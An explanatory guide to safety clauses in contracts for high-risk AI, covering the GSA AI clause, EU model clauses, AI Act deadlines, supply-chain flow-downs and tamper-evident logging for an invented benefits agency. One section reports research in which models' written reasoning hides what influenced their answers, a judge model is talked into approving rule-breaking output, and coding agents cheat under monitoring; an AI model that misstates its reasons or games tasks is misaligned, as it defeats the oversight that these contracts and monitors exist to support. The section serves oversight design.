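# Safety terms in contracts for high-risk AI: logs, audits, shutdown and liability

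## What these contracts contain and which model clauses exist

When an organisation buys an AI system for consequential work, such as deciding benefit claims or supporting military planning, safety terms in the purchase contract can set out how people will control the system once it is running. These terms specify what the system must record, who may inspect it, who may stop it, what each side must do after an incident, and who pays for harm. Most are ordinary commercial terms that lawyers used for outsourced payroll and cloud storage long before AI. The General Services Administration (GSA), which does much of the central purchasing for the US federal government, and the European Commission have published model wording for AI purchases.

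Safety terms matter most in a high-risk deployment, meaning a use in which errors can seriously harm people's safety, rights or livelihoods. The customer is the organisation that buys the system and uses it in its own work; the EU AI Act calls it the deployer. The vendor is the company that contracts to supply the system. Often a separate company, the model developer, trained the underlying model and has no contract with the customer.

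The worked example is an invented European benefits agency that pays a vendor €1.2 million a year for an agent, an AI system that carries out a task in several steps using tools such as databases and email. The vendor hosts the agent and runs it on another company's model. The agent screens 2,000 claims per working day, or 500,000 over a year of 250 working days. The fee works out at €100,000 a month, €4,800 per working day and €2.40 per claim. The agent can refuse a claim, and the claimant can then appeal. If it wrongly refuses one claim in a thousand, it will affect two people every working day and 500 a year.

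### What a contract adds to law and engineering

Law and engineering already constrain a system like this one. Statutes set duties for everyone in a given position, and a public authority usually enforces them according to its own schedule and priorities. Technical safeguards, such as a permission setting that keeps the agent out of the payments database, work without enforcement, but if one fails, the failure by itself doesn't give the agency a claim against anyone.

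A contract creates duties that one named party owes to another, with a remedy for breach. Suppose the vendor switches off the agent's record-keeping to save on storage. If the contract required those records, the agency can demand them, claim its losses and, if the breach is serious enough, end the contract. It does not have to persuade a regulator to get involved first.

A contract is also limited because it normally binds only the parties who signed it. The model developer has made no promises to the agency, and the person whose claim the agent refused is not a party to the contract. To reach the developer, drafters use a flow-down, a duty in the main contract that the vendor must also impose on its subcontractors. Remedies can also come too late to help, as when a claimant receives compensation after the rent is due. And the agency cannot enforce a term if it never notices the breach.

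The main terms are easiest to tell apart when something goes wrong. For example, the vendor might update the agent in March, and it starts refusing people with two part-time jobs because it counts one salary twice.

A *warranty* is a promise that a stated fact about the system is true or will stay true. If the vendor warranted that the agent applies the current benefit rules, the double counting breaches the warranty, and the agency can claim the resulting loss if it can prove the breach and the loss. An *indemnity* is a promise to cover the other party's losses from specified claims. If refused claimants sue the agency and the indemnity lists such suits, the vendor pays, under many wordings even if it was not careless. A *liability cap* is the most that one party can owe the other under the contract, often a multiple of the fees. With a cap of one year's fees, the vendor owes at most €1.2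 million, however many people the agent refused. A low cap can limit even a generous indemnity, so the two should be read together.

A *suspension right* lets a party interrupt use or supply without ending the contract. The agency would want to use it on the day it notices the double counting. Vendors also ask for suspension rights, typically to deal with misuse or unpaid bills, and a vendor that suspends supply can leave the agency with 2,000 claims a day and no staff to read them. *Termination for cause* ends the contract because the other party has broken it, usually after written notice and a period to repair the breach, which lawyers call notice and cure. This process is slow when a fault is harming people every day, and termination leaves the agency without the system.

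An *order of precedence* settles which document prevails when two conflict, so it can decide whether other terms have any effect. An AI purchase usually involves several documents, such as a signed agreement, the customer's special conditions, the vendor's standard terms, an acceptable-use policy and perhaps a web page that the vendor can edit. If the agency's conditions allow it to test the agent whenever it likes but the vendor's standard terms forbid benchmarking, the agency has a testing right only if its conditions rank higher. Precedence can also work against safety. Vendors put many of their own limits on dangerous uses into acceptable-use policies, and if the customer's terms outrank every other document, they also outrank those limits.

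### The GSA clause

The GSA clause, 552.239-7001 in the agency's acquisition regulation, went through several drafts in 2026, and its order of precedence was contentious from early on. GSA circulated a first draft in January and another in March (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, 2026). It sought comments on the March draft through the process it uses to update its Schedules, the pre-negotiated contracts from which federal agencies buy. That route bypassed traditional rulemaking and gave industry only until 20 March to respond (JD Supra, *GSA’s New Proposed “American AI” Clause for Schedule Contracts*). GSA then delayed the rollout and extended the deadline to 3 April (Wiley Rein, *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions*, 2026).

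GSA's March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), applied to purchases of any "Artificial Intelligence capabilities". It gave the government a licence to use the system "for any lawful Government purpose". It also barred the system from refusing requests because of the vendor's or developer's "discretionary policies", but did not require anyone to retrain a model to comply. The draft treated the clause as part of the schedule of supplies and services, which ranks first in federal commercial contracts, well above a supplier's licence terms. It also gave the clause precedence over any conflicting policies, terms or commercial agreements of the vendor or of any service provider behind the vendor.

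Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* described this combination as overriding vendors' safety policies, which is a fair description of the default. But the draft's last paragraph allowed the parties to an individual order to revise some parts of the clause by agreement, including the part that contained the licence and the ban on refusals. A vendor could therefore have negotiated use limits back into individual orders if the purchasing agency was willing. The precedence rule was not among the negotiable parts.

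Baker Botts also gave the example of a 200-person company that sells a document-analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The tool runs on a larger provider's model under a click-through agreement that the company cannot negotiate. The GSA clause takes precedence between the government and the company, but the click-through agreement still governs the company's relationship with the provider, because the provider never accepted any other terms. The company has therefore promised the government things it cannot require the provider to deliver, yet the March draft made it responsible for the provider's compliance.

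On 17 June GSA published a redraft in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. The notice, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), set a 3 August deadline for comments and left open whether a deviation, a formal rulemaking or both would follow. The redraft gave vendors much of what they had asked for. Letson and colleagues report that the licence is now limited to the purposes and scope of work in the contract. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) lists further protections, including notice and a chance to cure before termination for cause, and a carve-out for trade secrets. The redraft kept the ban on refusals based on the vendor's discretionary policies.

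GSA released the final text on 28 September, in an updated version of its memo RGO-2026-01. More than 75 comments had come in over the summer, as Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reported. The changes since March run mostly in the vendors' favour:

| | March draft | June redraft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | All AI capabilities | Large language models (LLMs), which generate text in reply to prompts, unless embedded in common commercial products or incidental to the purchase | Purchases in which an LLM is a material feature and handles government data |
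| Companies behind the vendor | Vendor answers for every service provider | Four flow-down clauses, one for each role in the supply chain | Flow-down to subcontractors that do AI work and handle government data |
| Foreign models | Ban on all foreign AI components | Preference for models that meet tests of ownership, jurisdiction and foreign influence | Foreign-control terms, with no duty to pass them down to fully open models or open-source components |
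| Accuracy and neutrality | "Commercial efforts" to follow the "Unbiased AI Principles" | The same principles, extended to training data, system prompts and other settings | "Reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity |

Not every change helped vendors. The final text lets the government suspend use of a model at any time, whereas the June redraft let it suspend a model until the vendor had dealt with its performance problems.

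According to Wiley Rein's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), the final clause still outranks any conflicting vendor policy, terms of service or commercial agreement. That includes click-wrap terms, which a user accepts by clicking, and browse-wrap terms, which purport to bind anyone who uses a website. This precedence rule has limits, so a drafter who depends on it should read the wording in the memo rather than a summary. The vendor must also use best efforts to vet the companies behind it, and can show compliance through flow-downs, signed attestations from subcontractors and a record of its checks. It must report a material violation within 72 hours to the contracting officer, the official who signs and manages the contract for the government. These vetting terms ease the position of the 200-person company somewhat, but a large model developer can still decline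 to sign.

GSA issued the clause as a class deviation, which lets an agency depart from its own published purchasing regulation for a whole class of contracts before formal rulemaking changes the regulation. Koses (2026), in *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275*, the original January version of the same memo, set out how GSA's deviations work. Contracting officers may use the new wording at once and must use it from the listed date. It stays in force until GSA rescinds it or writes it into the regulation. Officers may add it to an existing contract at their discretion, "with appropriate consideration", meaning that the vendor gets something of value in return.

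The listed date for this clause was 19 October 2026, and *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) relays a report by the trade publication Nextgov that it took effect that day. It binds GSA's purchasing staff directly, but it binds a vendor only once the vendor signs a contract that contains it. A federal AI contract from the summer of 2026 may therefore not include the clause, and GSA could withdraw the policy for future contracts without the notice and comment normally needed to repeal a regulation. GSA planned to add the clause to its Schedules through an update on 6 November.

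Critics of the earlier drafts mostly welcomed the final text. Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, quotes Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, who called it a "significant improvement", and Jessica Tillipman, a procurement-law scholar at George Washington University, whose proposed test for sensitive usage data closely resembles a definition in the text. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation made the complaint most useful to contract drafters. The government keeps a right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content", and she did not know exactly what that phrase means. When a contract leaves such a term undefined, the party running the test decides what it means. A vendor could make the same complaint if a European agency reserved a right to test for "unfair outcomes" without defining them.

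### The EU model clauses

The European model clauses grew out of standard terms that Amsterdam wrote in 2018 for buying algorithmic systems. A network of public buyers supported by the European Commission built on those terms and published the first European version in September 2023. The EU institutions were still negotiating the AI Act then, so that version followed the Commission's proposal. The February 2025 version follows the Act as adopted. It has a full form for systems that the Act classes as high-risk, and a light form for other systems that may still put health, safety or fundamental rights at risk. A commentary explains how to use them.

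The full form turns the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into promises from the vendor to the customer. It covers risk management, data quality, technical documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity, as well as audits and rights in data sets. The parties fill in annexes, starting with a description of the system and its intended purpose. The wording of that description matters for the benefits agency because "screening claims" and "screening and refusing claims" are different purposes, and the vendor's promises apply to whichever one the annex names.

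Public bodies are not legally required to use the EU model clauses, which do not state an official position of the Commission. The clauses bind the parties only after signature, and a vendor can ask to remove any of them. They leave price, delivery, intellectual property, liability and governing law to the main agreement, to which the customer attaches them as a schedule. If the customer does not set the order of precedence, the vendor's standard terms may rank above the clauses.

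Whether the GSA template applies also depends on the technology and the data, while the EU template applies according to use. A federal chatbot that helps staff find meeting rooms can fall under the GSA clause because it is an LLM that handles government data, but it would not need the full European form. A simple statistical model that scores benefit claims is outside the GSA clause because it is not an LLM, but what it decides brings it under the full European form. For high-risk deployments, the European test is the better guide to which contracts need strong terms. The GSA clause has the advantage that the agency's purchasing staff must use it, and few other customers could impose it on a large vendor. Zava, who recommends the clause's structure to private buyers, warns them not to assume they have GSA's bargaining power.

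### Which duties of the EU AI Act apply today

The EU model clauses lean on the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, so it matters which parts of the Act are already law in practice. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Annex III lists its high-risk uses, and one entry covers AI with which public authorities assess people's eligibility for essential public benefits, or grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The agency's agent plainly belongs there. In 2026 the EU amended the timetable through a law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed the high-risk duties:

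| Duties under the Act | Date in the 2024 text | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on certain practices, such as social scoring | 2 February 2025 | Apply |
| Duties of developers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Apply |
| High-risk duties for uses in Annex III, including benefit decisions | 2 August 2026 | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | Postponed to 2 August 2028 |

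The third row matters most for the benefits agency. Until December 2027, the Act does not require the agency's vendor to manage risks, document the system, build in automatic record-keeping and human oversight, or put the agent through the Act's conformity assessment. Nor does the agency yet have to assign trained people to oversee the agent, keep its records or assess its effect on fundamental rights. But the General Data Protection Regulation has restricted fully automated decisions with legal effects since 2018, and these include fully automated refusals of benefits.

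The wait may be longer than the table shows, because the Act's transitional rules, as adopted in 2024, generally exempt systems already in use before the high-risk duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. The rules set a final deadline of 2 August 2030 for systems meant for public authorities. Under those rules, an agency that starts using its agent in early 2027 and never changes its design significantly could run it for more than three years, processing over 1.5 million claims at 500,000 a year, before the high-risk duties apply.

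A contract can impose duties on a vendor before the Act applies. If the agency signs the full form of the EU model clauses in January 2027, the vendor owes it record-keeping, oversight and documentation from the start of the contract. Until the Act applies, these duties are only contractual, so the agency must enforce them itself. No regulator will fine the vendor for a breach during that time, and a claimant who is not a party to the contract normally cannot rely on it.

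## Finding out who can record, inspect and stop the system

A safety term works only if the company that signs it can do what it promises. If the benefits agency's vendor promises to keep the same model for a year and the developer retires that model after six months, the agency has a claim for breach of contract, but the model has still changed. So before anyone drafts a clause on logs or shutdown, the agency should find out which company can record, inspect and stop the system. That depends mostly on where the system runs.

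### Where the system runs

In a vendor-hosted service, the customer logs in over the internet and the vendor runs the whole system, often on machines it rents from a cloud company. With a customer cloud account, the customer rents the model directly from a cloud company such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google, and any vendor software runs inside that account.

In a self-hosted installation, the model runs on machines the customer controls, sometimes without an internet connection, as on classified military networks. Customers who self-host usually choose an open-weight model. Its developer has published the weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model responds, so anyone can download and run a copy. Some developers also license closed models for installation on a customer's site, usually without letting the customer alter them.

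| | Vendor-hosted service | Customer cloud account | Self-hosted open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the logs | Vendor; the customer sees what the vendor exports | Customer, if it has turned logging on; the cloud company keeps its own platform records | Customer |
| Change the model | Vendor, or the developer behind it | Developer and cloud company release and retire versions; the customer picks from those on offer | Customer |
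| Refuse a request | Vendor, host and developer | Cloud company, developer and customer | Customer, though refusals from the developer's training remain |
| Cut access | Vendor and its suppliers; the customer can lock the system out of its own databases | Customer; the cloud company can suspend the account | Customer |
| Restore service | Vendor, if its suppliers cooperate | Customer for its own settings; cloud company for outages and suspensions | Customer, with its own staff and spare machines |

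These are the usual positions, but products differ, so the agency should ask the vendor to demonstrate each action before signature rather than describe it. For example, the vendor could pull up last week's log for one claim, name the exact model version that handled it, then disable the agent and restart it. If the vendor has to open a support ticket with another company to do any of this, that company controls that action.

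Cloud services often do not save prompts and replies unless the customer turns that setting on, so an agency with its own account can have full rights to the logs but find that none were saved.

Refusals are harder to trace because they can come from the model's training, from filters that the host runs around the model, or from the system prompt, the standing instructions written by whoever configures the model. GSA's March ban on refusals did not require retraining, so it could apply only to the filters, the instructions and the vendor's rules on use. Law firms disagree about whether the ban remained in June. Letson and colleagues list it among the provisions that GSA left largely unchanged, while *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) reports that GSA removed it.

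Self-hosting gives the customer the most control. Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, quotes a July letter in which more than 230 companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI, argued for open-weight models partly because they help users avoid depending on a single provider. Several of those companies have a commercial interest in open models, but the point about dependence is sound, because no one can remotely withdraw a copy the customer has downloaded.

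The customer also takes on all the work. No one is obliged to tell it about a flaw in the model, and its own staff have to restart the system, even outside working hours. In that arrangement, a shutdown clause is mostly an instruction to those staff, and an agency without engineers may be worse off than one with a good vendor.

### The companies behind the vendor

The benefits agency deals with one vendor, but at least three kinds of work go into its agent. A developer trains the model. A cloud host runs it and answers requests. An integrator chooses the model, writes its instructions, connects it to the claims database and sets up its safeguards. Some large technology companies do all three, but often the customer deals only with the integrator.

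The customer usually cannot enforce its contract against the other companies because they did not sign it, a limit that lawyers call privity of contract. If the cloud host deletes records that the agency needed, it has not broken any promise to the agency. It may not have broken its contract with the integrator either, if its standard terms allow deletion after 30 days.

A flow-down deals with part of this, because it gives the integrator a claim if the host breaks the promise. The agency still has to go through the integrator, which may be reluctant to sue its main supplier or may have gone bankrupt. Many European legal systems let two companies give a third an enforceable right under their contract, so the agency can ask the integrator to negotiate such a right with the host. The agency can also sign a short agreement directly with the host that covers only the few things it needs. Large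 hosts seldom agree to either for a small customer.

### Three versions of flow-down in the GSA clause

GSA has tried three ways of reaching the companies behind the vendor, and a drafter elsewhere can learn from all of them.

GSA's March draft made the vendor responsible for every "Service Provider", which it defined as any outside company that "directly or indirectly provides, operates, or licenses an AI system". It assigned many duties to "the Contractor and Service Provider". For example, both had to delete all government data when the contract ended and certify the deletion in writing. But the provider had not signed the contract, so the government could hold only the vendor to these duties. The vendor also had to give 30 days' notice before adding a provider and ensure that the new one complied.

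This was simpler for the government, which had one company to pursue whatever went wrong. Vendors risked more than ordinary damages. Baker Botts pointed to the False Claims Act, a US statute that allows triple damages, plus a penalty for each false claim, against companies that knowingly bill the government falsely. A memo from the White House budget office had called compliance "material to contract eligibility and payment", so in the firm's view each invoice could become a false claim if the vendor's provider was out of compliance. The statute requires knowledge or reckless disregard of the truth, which would protect a vendor whose provider had deceived it but would give less protection to one that promised compliance with no means of checking.

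The June redraft assigned duties by role. Crowell & Moring explain that it defined a developer, a system operator (the host), a system integrator and a service provider (the company that delivers the finished product to government users). A company with two roles received two flow-down clauses. The vendor had to identify who held each role, exercise due diligence over all of them, and report any known failure to comply within 72 hours. If a supplier would not accept the flow-down, the vendor could instead obtain a signed attestation from someone with authority at the supplier that it had met the requirements.

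An attestation is easier to get than a renegotiated contract, but someone at the supplier still has to sign it. Pullin and colleagues noted that some providers have no contract with the government and may not know they are supporting a federal contract.

Companies at opposite ends of the supply chain objected. Palantir, which sells a platform that runs other companies' models, called it "irrational" to hold a platform provider responsible for every aspect of how a third party's AI behaves. Nvidia complained that the duties would fall on publishers of open models who might never receive government data. It argued that these publishers could not meet the flow-down terms, so the rule would shut their models out of government work. PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, also called the flow-down duties unworkable for developers of open-weight models.

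The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) made the most detailed case for integrators. It argued that most contractors configure or use a model that someone else runs, so they cannot stop a commercial provider's staff from reviewing content or compel the provider to disclose the model's intermediate steps. The redrafted clause also required contractors to state within 30 days of award whether anyone had configured the model to comply with foreign laws, information that providers typically do not give their customers.

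The association asked that vendors be required to make only commercially reasonable efforts where they depend on a provider's cooperation. It also wanted a safe harbour that would free a vendor from liability if it failed to comply because a provider refused to change its terms or release information. The complaint is fair, but a full safe harbour would leave the customer with nobody to hold responsible and would reward vendors for choosing uncooperative providers.

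GSA dropped the four roles in the final text. According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, a subcontractor is now a firm that supplies the vendor or another subcontractor in connection with the contract and handles government data. This definition comes close to the principle Bruce Andrews of Nvidia had stated, that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship". The flow-down covers subcontractors that design, develop, deploy, operate or monitor the AI.

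The vendor must use "best efforts" to vet these subcontractors, which US lawyers generally read as a demanding standard, although courts disagree about how demanding. The standard concerns the care the vendor takes, so a vendor can meet it and still hire a subcontractor that breaks the rules. Will reports that the vendor remains responsible for implementing the clause, which gives integrators much less protection than the safe harbour they wanted. A drafter who borrows this wording should add a sentence saying who bears the loss when a well-vetted subcontractor fails.

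The exemption from passing down the foreign-control terms covers "fully open" models, whose developers publish the code and training data as well as the weights. Few developers publish that much, and models with only open weights do not get the exemption. However, a developer whose model the vendor merely downloads handles no government data, so it seems to fall outside the definition of a subcontractor anyway. The vendor would still have to meet the terms itself.

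The data test suits a clause about safeguarding data, but it would serve the benefits agency less well because the agency's main worry is wrongful refusals. If a vendor sends claims to a developer's own servers, the developer handles the data and the flow-down should cover it. If a cloud company runs the same model and keeps the claims away from the developer, the flow-down covers the cloud company but apparently not the developer. The developer still decides how the next version will behave and when to withdraw the current one. The agency's flow-down should therefore cover any company that can read its data, change how the agent behaves or interrupt the service.

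### Article 25 of the EU AI Act

GSA's flow-down depends on the vendor's bargaining power, whereas Article 25 of the EU AI Act legally requires an agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and the companies that supply its parts. The provider is broadly the company that develops the system and markets it under its own name. For the benefits agency's agent, that is the integrator. The integrator and its suppliers must specify in writing the information, capabilities, technical access and other help that the integrator needs to comply with the Act.

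The duty binds both sides, so an integrator can tell a reluctant developer that the law requires an agreement. A vendor cannot make that argument under GSA's clause. Article 25 exempts suppliers that release tools and components under a free and open-source licence, but the exemption does not cover general-purpose AI models. As written, the article therefore requires even the developer of an open-weight language model to have a written agreement with the integrator. A developer seems unlikely to sign one with everybody who downloads its model, so the licence may have to serve as the agreement.

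Article 25 is one of the postponed high-risk duties, so it will not apply to benefit decisions until December 2027. The agreement it requires has to cover only what the integrator needs to comply with the Act. It could easily leave out terms the agency needs, such as a right for the agency's own auditor to test the model or a promise to warn the agency before a suspension. The agency is also not a party to the agreement, so it has the same privity problem as before.

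Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to give documentation to companies that build those models into their own systems, though many open-source models are exempt. The agency can require the integrator to obtain that documentation and pass on whatever it can share without breaching confidentiality.

The article can also turn a customer into a provider. If the agency bought a general document-summarising tool and used it to decide claims, it would change the tool's purpose to a high-risk one and take on the provider's duties once they apply. The original provider would normally have to cooperate and supply information, unless it had clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. The agency should therefore check the supplier's terms for such a sentence before it buys.

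### Which of the agency's rights fail

Suppose the agency's vendor is an integrator that calls a developer's model, which runs in a third company's cloud. The integrator accepted the cloud company's standard terms online, and the agency's contract has no flow-down clause.

| Right in the agency's contract | What the integrator can deliver alone | What fails without a flow-down |
|---|---|---|
| Full record of each claim | The prompts it sent, the replies and the agent's actions | The cloud company's records of which filters ran and which staff opened the data |
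| 30 working days' notice of a model change | Notice of changes to its own instructions and tools | Timely notice of changes by the developer or cloud company |
| Audit | Access to its own offices, code and test system | Inspection of the cloud company or the developer |
| Shutdown | A halt to all requests and to the agent's actions | Nothing, if every request passes through the integrator |
| Restored service | A restart of its own software | Reversal of a suspension by the cloud company |
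| Deletion at the end | Deletion of its own copies | Deletion of the cloud company's copies |

The agency's shutdown right still works because the integrator sends the agency's claims to the model and can stop doing so without anyone's permission. The other rights all depend in part on companies that have no obligations to the agency.

If the cloud company's terms give the integrator only 10 working days' notice that a model version will end, the integrator cannot give the agency 30. The agency loses 20 working days of testing, during which 40,000 claims arrive. It can either process them with a model it has not finished testing or leave them waiting. Processing them would mean wrongly refusing 40 people even at the old error rate of one in a thousand, and the agency doesn't yet know whether the new version is worse. It can claim against the integrator for breach, but that would not restore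 the lost testing time.

A suspension is more abrupt. The cloud company might freeze the integrator's account over an unpaid bill from another project. After five working days, the agency has 10,000 unread claims, and €24,000 of its annual fee covers a week without service. The integrator has broken its promise to restore service, but only the cloud company can end the freeze.

The agency will probably not get a flow-down for everything. If €0.20 of the €2.40 fee per claim pays for use of the model, the cloud company and the developer together earn €100,000 a year from the agency's work, and neither is likely to rewrite its standard terms for that amount. So the agency should press for the few promises it most needs: notice of model changes, warning before a suspension, preservation of records after an incident, and deletion. For the rest, it could accept attestations or an independent auditor's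 report on the cloud company's security.

If the cloud company refuses even those, the agency can have the integrator run the agent in the agency's own cloud account. The agency would then control the logging settings and choose among the available model versions, and the cloud company could no longer stop the service because the integrator hadn't paid its bills. But the agency must accept the cloud company's standard terms itself, and the integrator will reasonably decline responsibility for parts it no longer runs. The developer could still retire the model, so the agency should also ask for something the integrator can deliver without anyone else's consent, such as keeping a second developer's model ready and tested on the agency's claims.

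## Specifying the logs: content, custody and retention

Once the benefits agency knows which company can record the agent's work, the contract has to specify what that company must record. A promise to keep "appropriate logs" leaves that choice to the vendor. Many systems mainly record what engineers need to fix outages, such as response times and error codes, which don't show why the agent refused a claim. A better standard is that someone outside both organisations, such as a court-appointed expert, could reconstruct any single decision from the log.

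### The record of one decision

| Field | What to record | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The claim as the agent received it, with attachments | Nobody can tell a bad decision from bad data |
| Model version | The exact version and its settings, including the one that controls randomness | Nobody can link a fault to an update |
| System instructions | The full text in force at that moment, or a pointer to a stored copy | The integrator can change the agent's behaviour without a trace |
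| Retrieved documents | The passages the agent read, as they stood then | A saved link leads to rules that have since changed |
| Tool calls | Each request to a database or other tool, with its exact values, and the reply | Nobody can find the step that failed |
| Output | The decision, the letter, and any filter that changed or blocked the text | The agency can't show what the claimant received |
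| Human action | Who reviewed the case, what they saw, how long they took and what they changed | A caseworker who approves everything in two seconds looks like a careful one |
| Time and identity | The time of each step and the person or program that performed it | Staff take the blame for what the software did |

Suppose a claimant earns €900 and €700 a month from two part-time jobs, and the income limit is €2,000. After the faulty March update, the agent retrieves both figures from the payroll database but sends 900, 900 and 700 to a calculator tool, gets back €2,500 and refuses the claim. If the tool calls are logged, an outsider can see that the database returned the correct figures and the agent counted one twice, so the agency has a warranty claim. If the database had returned the €900 twice, the fault would have been in the agency's own data, but the refusal letter would have looked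 the same.

An investigator usually can't settle the question by running the claim again, because language models often vary their replies between runs and the developer may have retired the version that made the decision by the time of an appeal. The log therefore needs to hold the content itself, or pointers to copies that nobody can overwrite.

The log of a single claim also won't show who approved the March update. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a chronological, tamper-evident ledger that covers events in the system's life as well as its decisions. The agency could get much of the benefit from a simpler record that lists every change to the model, instructions or tools, with the date and the name of the person who approved it.

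US records law gives public bodies limited help in deciding what to keep. The National Archives issued guidance in August 2026, but it offers no "one size fits all" approach to preserving AI material (Graham, 2026, *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records*). An agency that wants the AI agent's tool calls has to ask for them in the contract.

### Why actions are better evidence than explanations

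Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but developers often show customers only a summary, which a different model may have written. These summaries are much weaker evidence than the tool-call entries, though drafters like to ask for them because they read like a caseworker's notes. Ordinary software logs each tool call while executing it, so the entry does not depend on the model's description of what it did. The model generates its reasoning like any other text, and nothing guarantees that this text matches the computation behind the decision.

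In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning reveals what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions, then asked the same questions with a hint in the prompt that pointed to one answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers took the hint to have influenced it and checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of those cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. If a benefits agent behaved similarly, it might refuse a claim because of the applicant's postcode but write reasoning that mentions only income.

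tianpan.co's *The Explainability Trap* (2026) relays two more results. Anthropic researchers inserted known concepts directly into the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.1, and the model detected and correctly reported them only about 20% of the time. That is an odd laboratory task, so the 20% is not an estimate of how many ordinary explanations are true. The other experiment bears more directly on oversight. A small model acting as a judge correctly recognised that another model's output broke the rules. When the researchers also showed it the other model's reasoning, the reasoning reliably persuaded the judge that the output was fine. A caseworker who reads a fluent rationale beside each refusal might make the same mistake, though the experiment did not test people.

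These measurements come from models that developers have since replaced, and newer ones may do better or worse. Reasoning text is still useful. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2025 that a monitor with access to a coding agent's reasoning caught more cheating than one with access only to its actions. So the agency should keep the reasoning where the developer makes it available, label it as the model's own text, and use it for leads but not as proof of why the agent decided something.

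This affects the explanations the agency owes claimants. The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) include an optional article requiring the vendor to supply all the information needed to explain how the system produced a particular output. The affected person must also have a chance to verify it. A vendor could try to meet this duty by asking the model why it refused the claim. The agency can prevent that by adding a sentence that requires every explanation to cite the recorded inputs, rules and tool calls.

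### Who can read the log, and who could alter it

A log of benefit claims contains incomes, illnesses and family disputes, so the contract should name the roles that may read it and require a record each time someone does. The "eyes off" rule in GSA's March draft is a useful model. It restricted human review of government data to what was strictly necessary for running the service or responding to incidents. The vendor had to log and justify each access and let the government see the log. The final clause, as Will reports, lets hosting, support, security and maintenance companies access the data "only to the extent necessary" to perform the contract.

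Controlling who can write to the logs matters as much as controlling who can read them. The agent's software should be able to add entries but not change old ones, and no single person should be able to delete entries ahead of schedule. These restrictions do not help much if the vendor administers them, because the vendor may have something to hide. The agency needs a way to detect changes without having to trust the vendor.

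Hash chaining provides one. A hash function turns any text into a short fixed-length code. With a standard function such as SHA-256, changing one character of the text produces a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same one. The chain works like this:

1. The software takes the first record, adds a fixed starting value and computes the hash of the two together. Call it h₁.
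2. It takes the second record, adds h₁ and computes h₂.
3. It continues in the same way, so that hₙ = SHA-256(recordₙ, hₙ₋₁). Each hash depends on every record before it.
4. At set times, the vendor sends the latest hash to the agency, which stores it where the vendor cannot reach it.
5. To check the log, an auditor recomputes the chain from the records and compares the result with the agency's stored hash.

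The agent processes 2,000 claims each working day and records 12 steps per claim, so it writes 24,000 records a day. If someone at the vendor later edits record 9,000, its hash changes, as do the hashes of the 15,000 records after it, and the day's final hash no longer matches the agency's copy.

Contracts that require only "cryptographic logs" tend to omit the fourth step. Without it, the vendor could edit a record and recompute the rest of the chain in about a second, leaving no sign of the change. Even with it, the vendor can still rewrite anything recorded since it last sent a hash, so the interval between hashes matters. Sending one at the end of each day could leave 2,000 claims open to alteration, compared with about 250 if the vendor sends one every hour of an eight-hour day.

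A hash chain proves only that nobody changed the records after the vendor sent the hash. It can't detect an entry that was false when it was recorded or an action that the software never recorded. The agency should therefore compare the log with its own figures. If the agency sent 140 refusal letters on Tuesday and the log contains 137 refusals, the log is incomplete.

Chains also make deletion awkward, since removing one claimant's data breaks the links. The usual solution is to hash each record with its own random value and build the chain from those hashes. The vendor can then delete a record and its random value without breaking the chain. Benefit records are partly guessable, so without the random value someone could hash every plausible income for a known claimant until one matched the stored hash.

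### The AI Act and the two templates

Articles 12, 19 and 26 of the EU AI Act, which cover logging by high-risk systems, are among the duties postponed to December 2027.

| | EU AI Act | EU model clauses | GSA clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Events relevant to risks, substantial modifications and monitoring | Events relevant to risks and substantial modifications | Intermediate actions, choice of model, sources retrieved and human access |
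| Retention | At least six months, for the logs that each party controls | The whole agreement, for logs the vendor controls | No general period in the March draft |
| Customer's access | Not specified in these articles | Real-time access, as an option | Through a documented interface for software |
| End of contract | Not specified in these articles | Vendor hands the logs over | Vendor deletes government data unless told otherwise in writing |

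The Act lists specific log fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. For a benefits agent, the Act describes what the logs should make possible and leaves the choice of fields to the provider. The model clauses do much the same, but omit two of the purposes in Article 12, which are to support the provider's monitoring after sale and the customer's monitoring in use. An agency that signs the template without changes could therefore receive logs that record hazards but not ordinary decisions. To avoid this, it should attach the field list as an annex.

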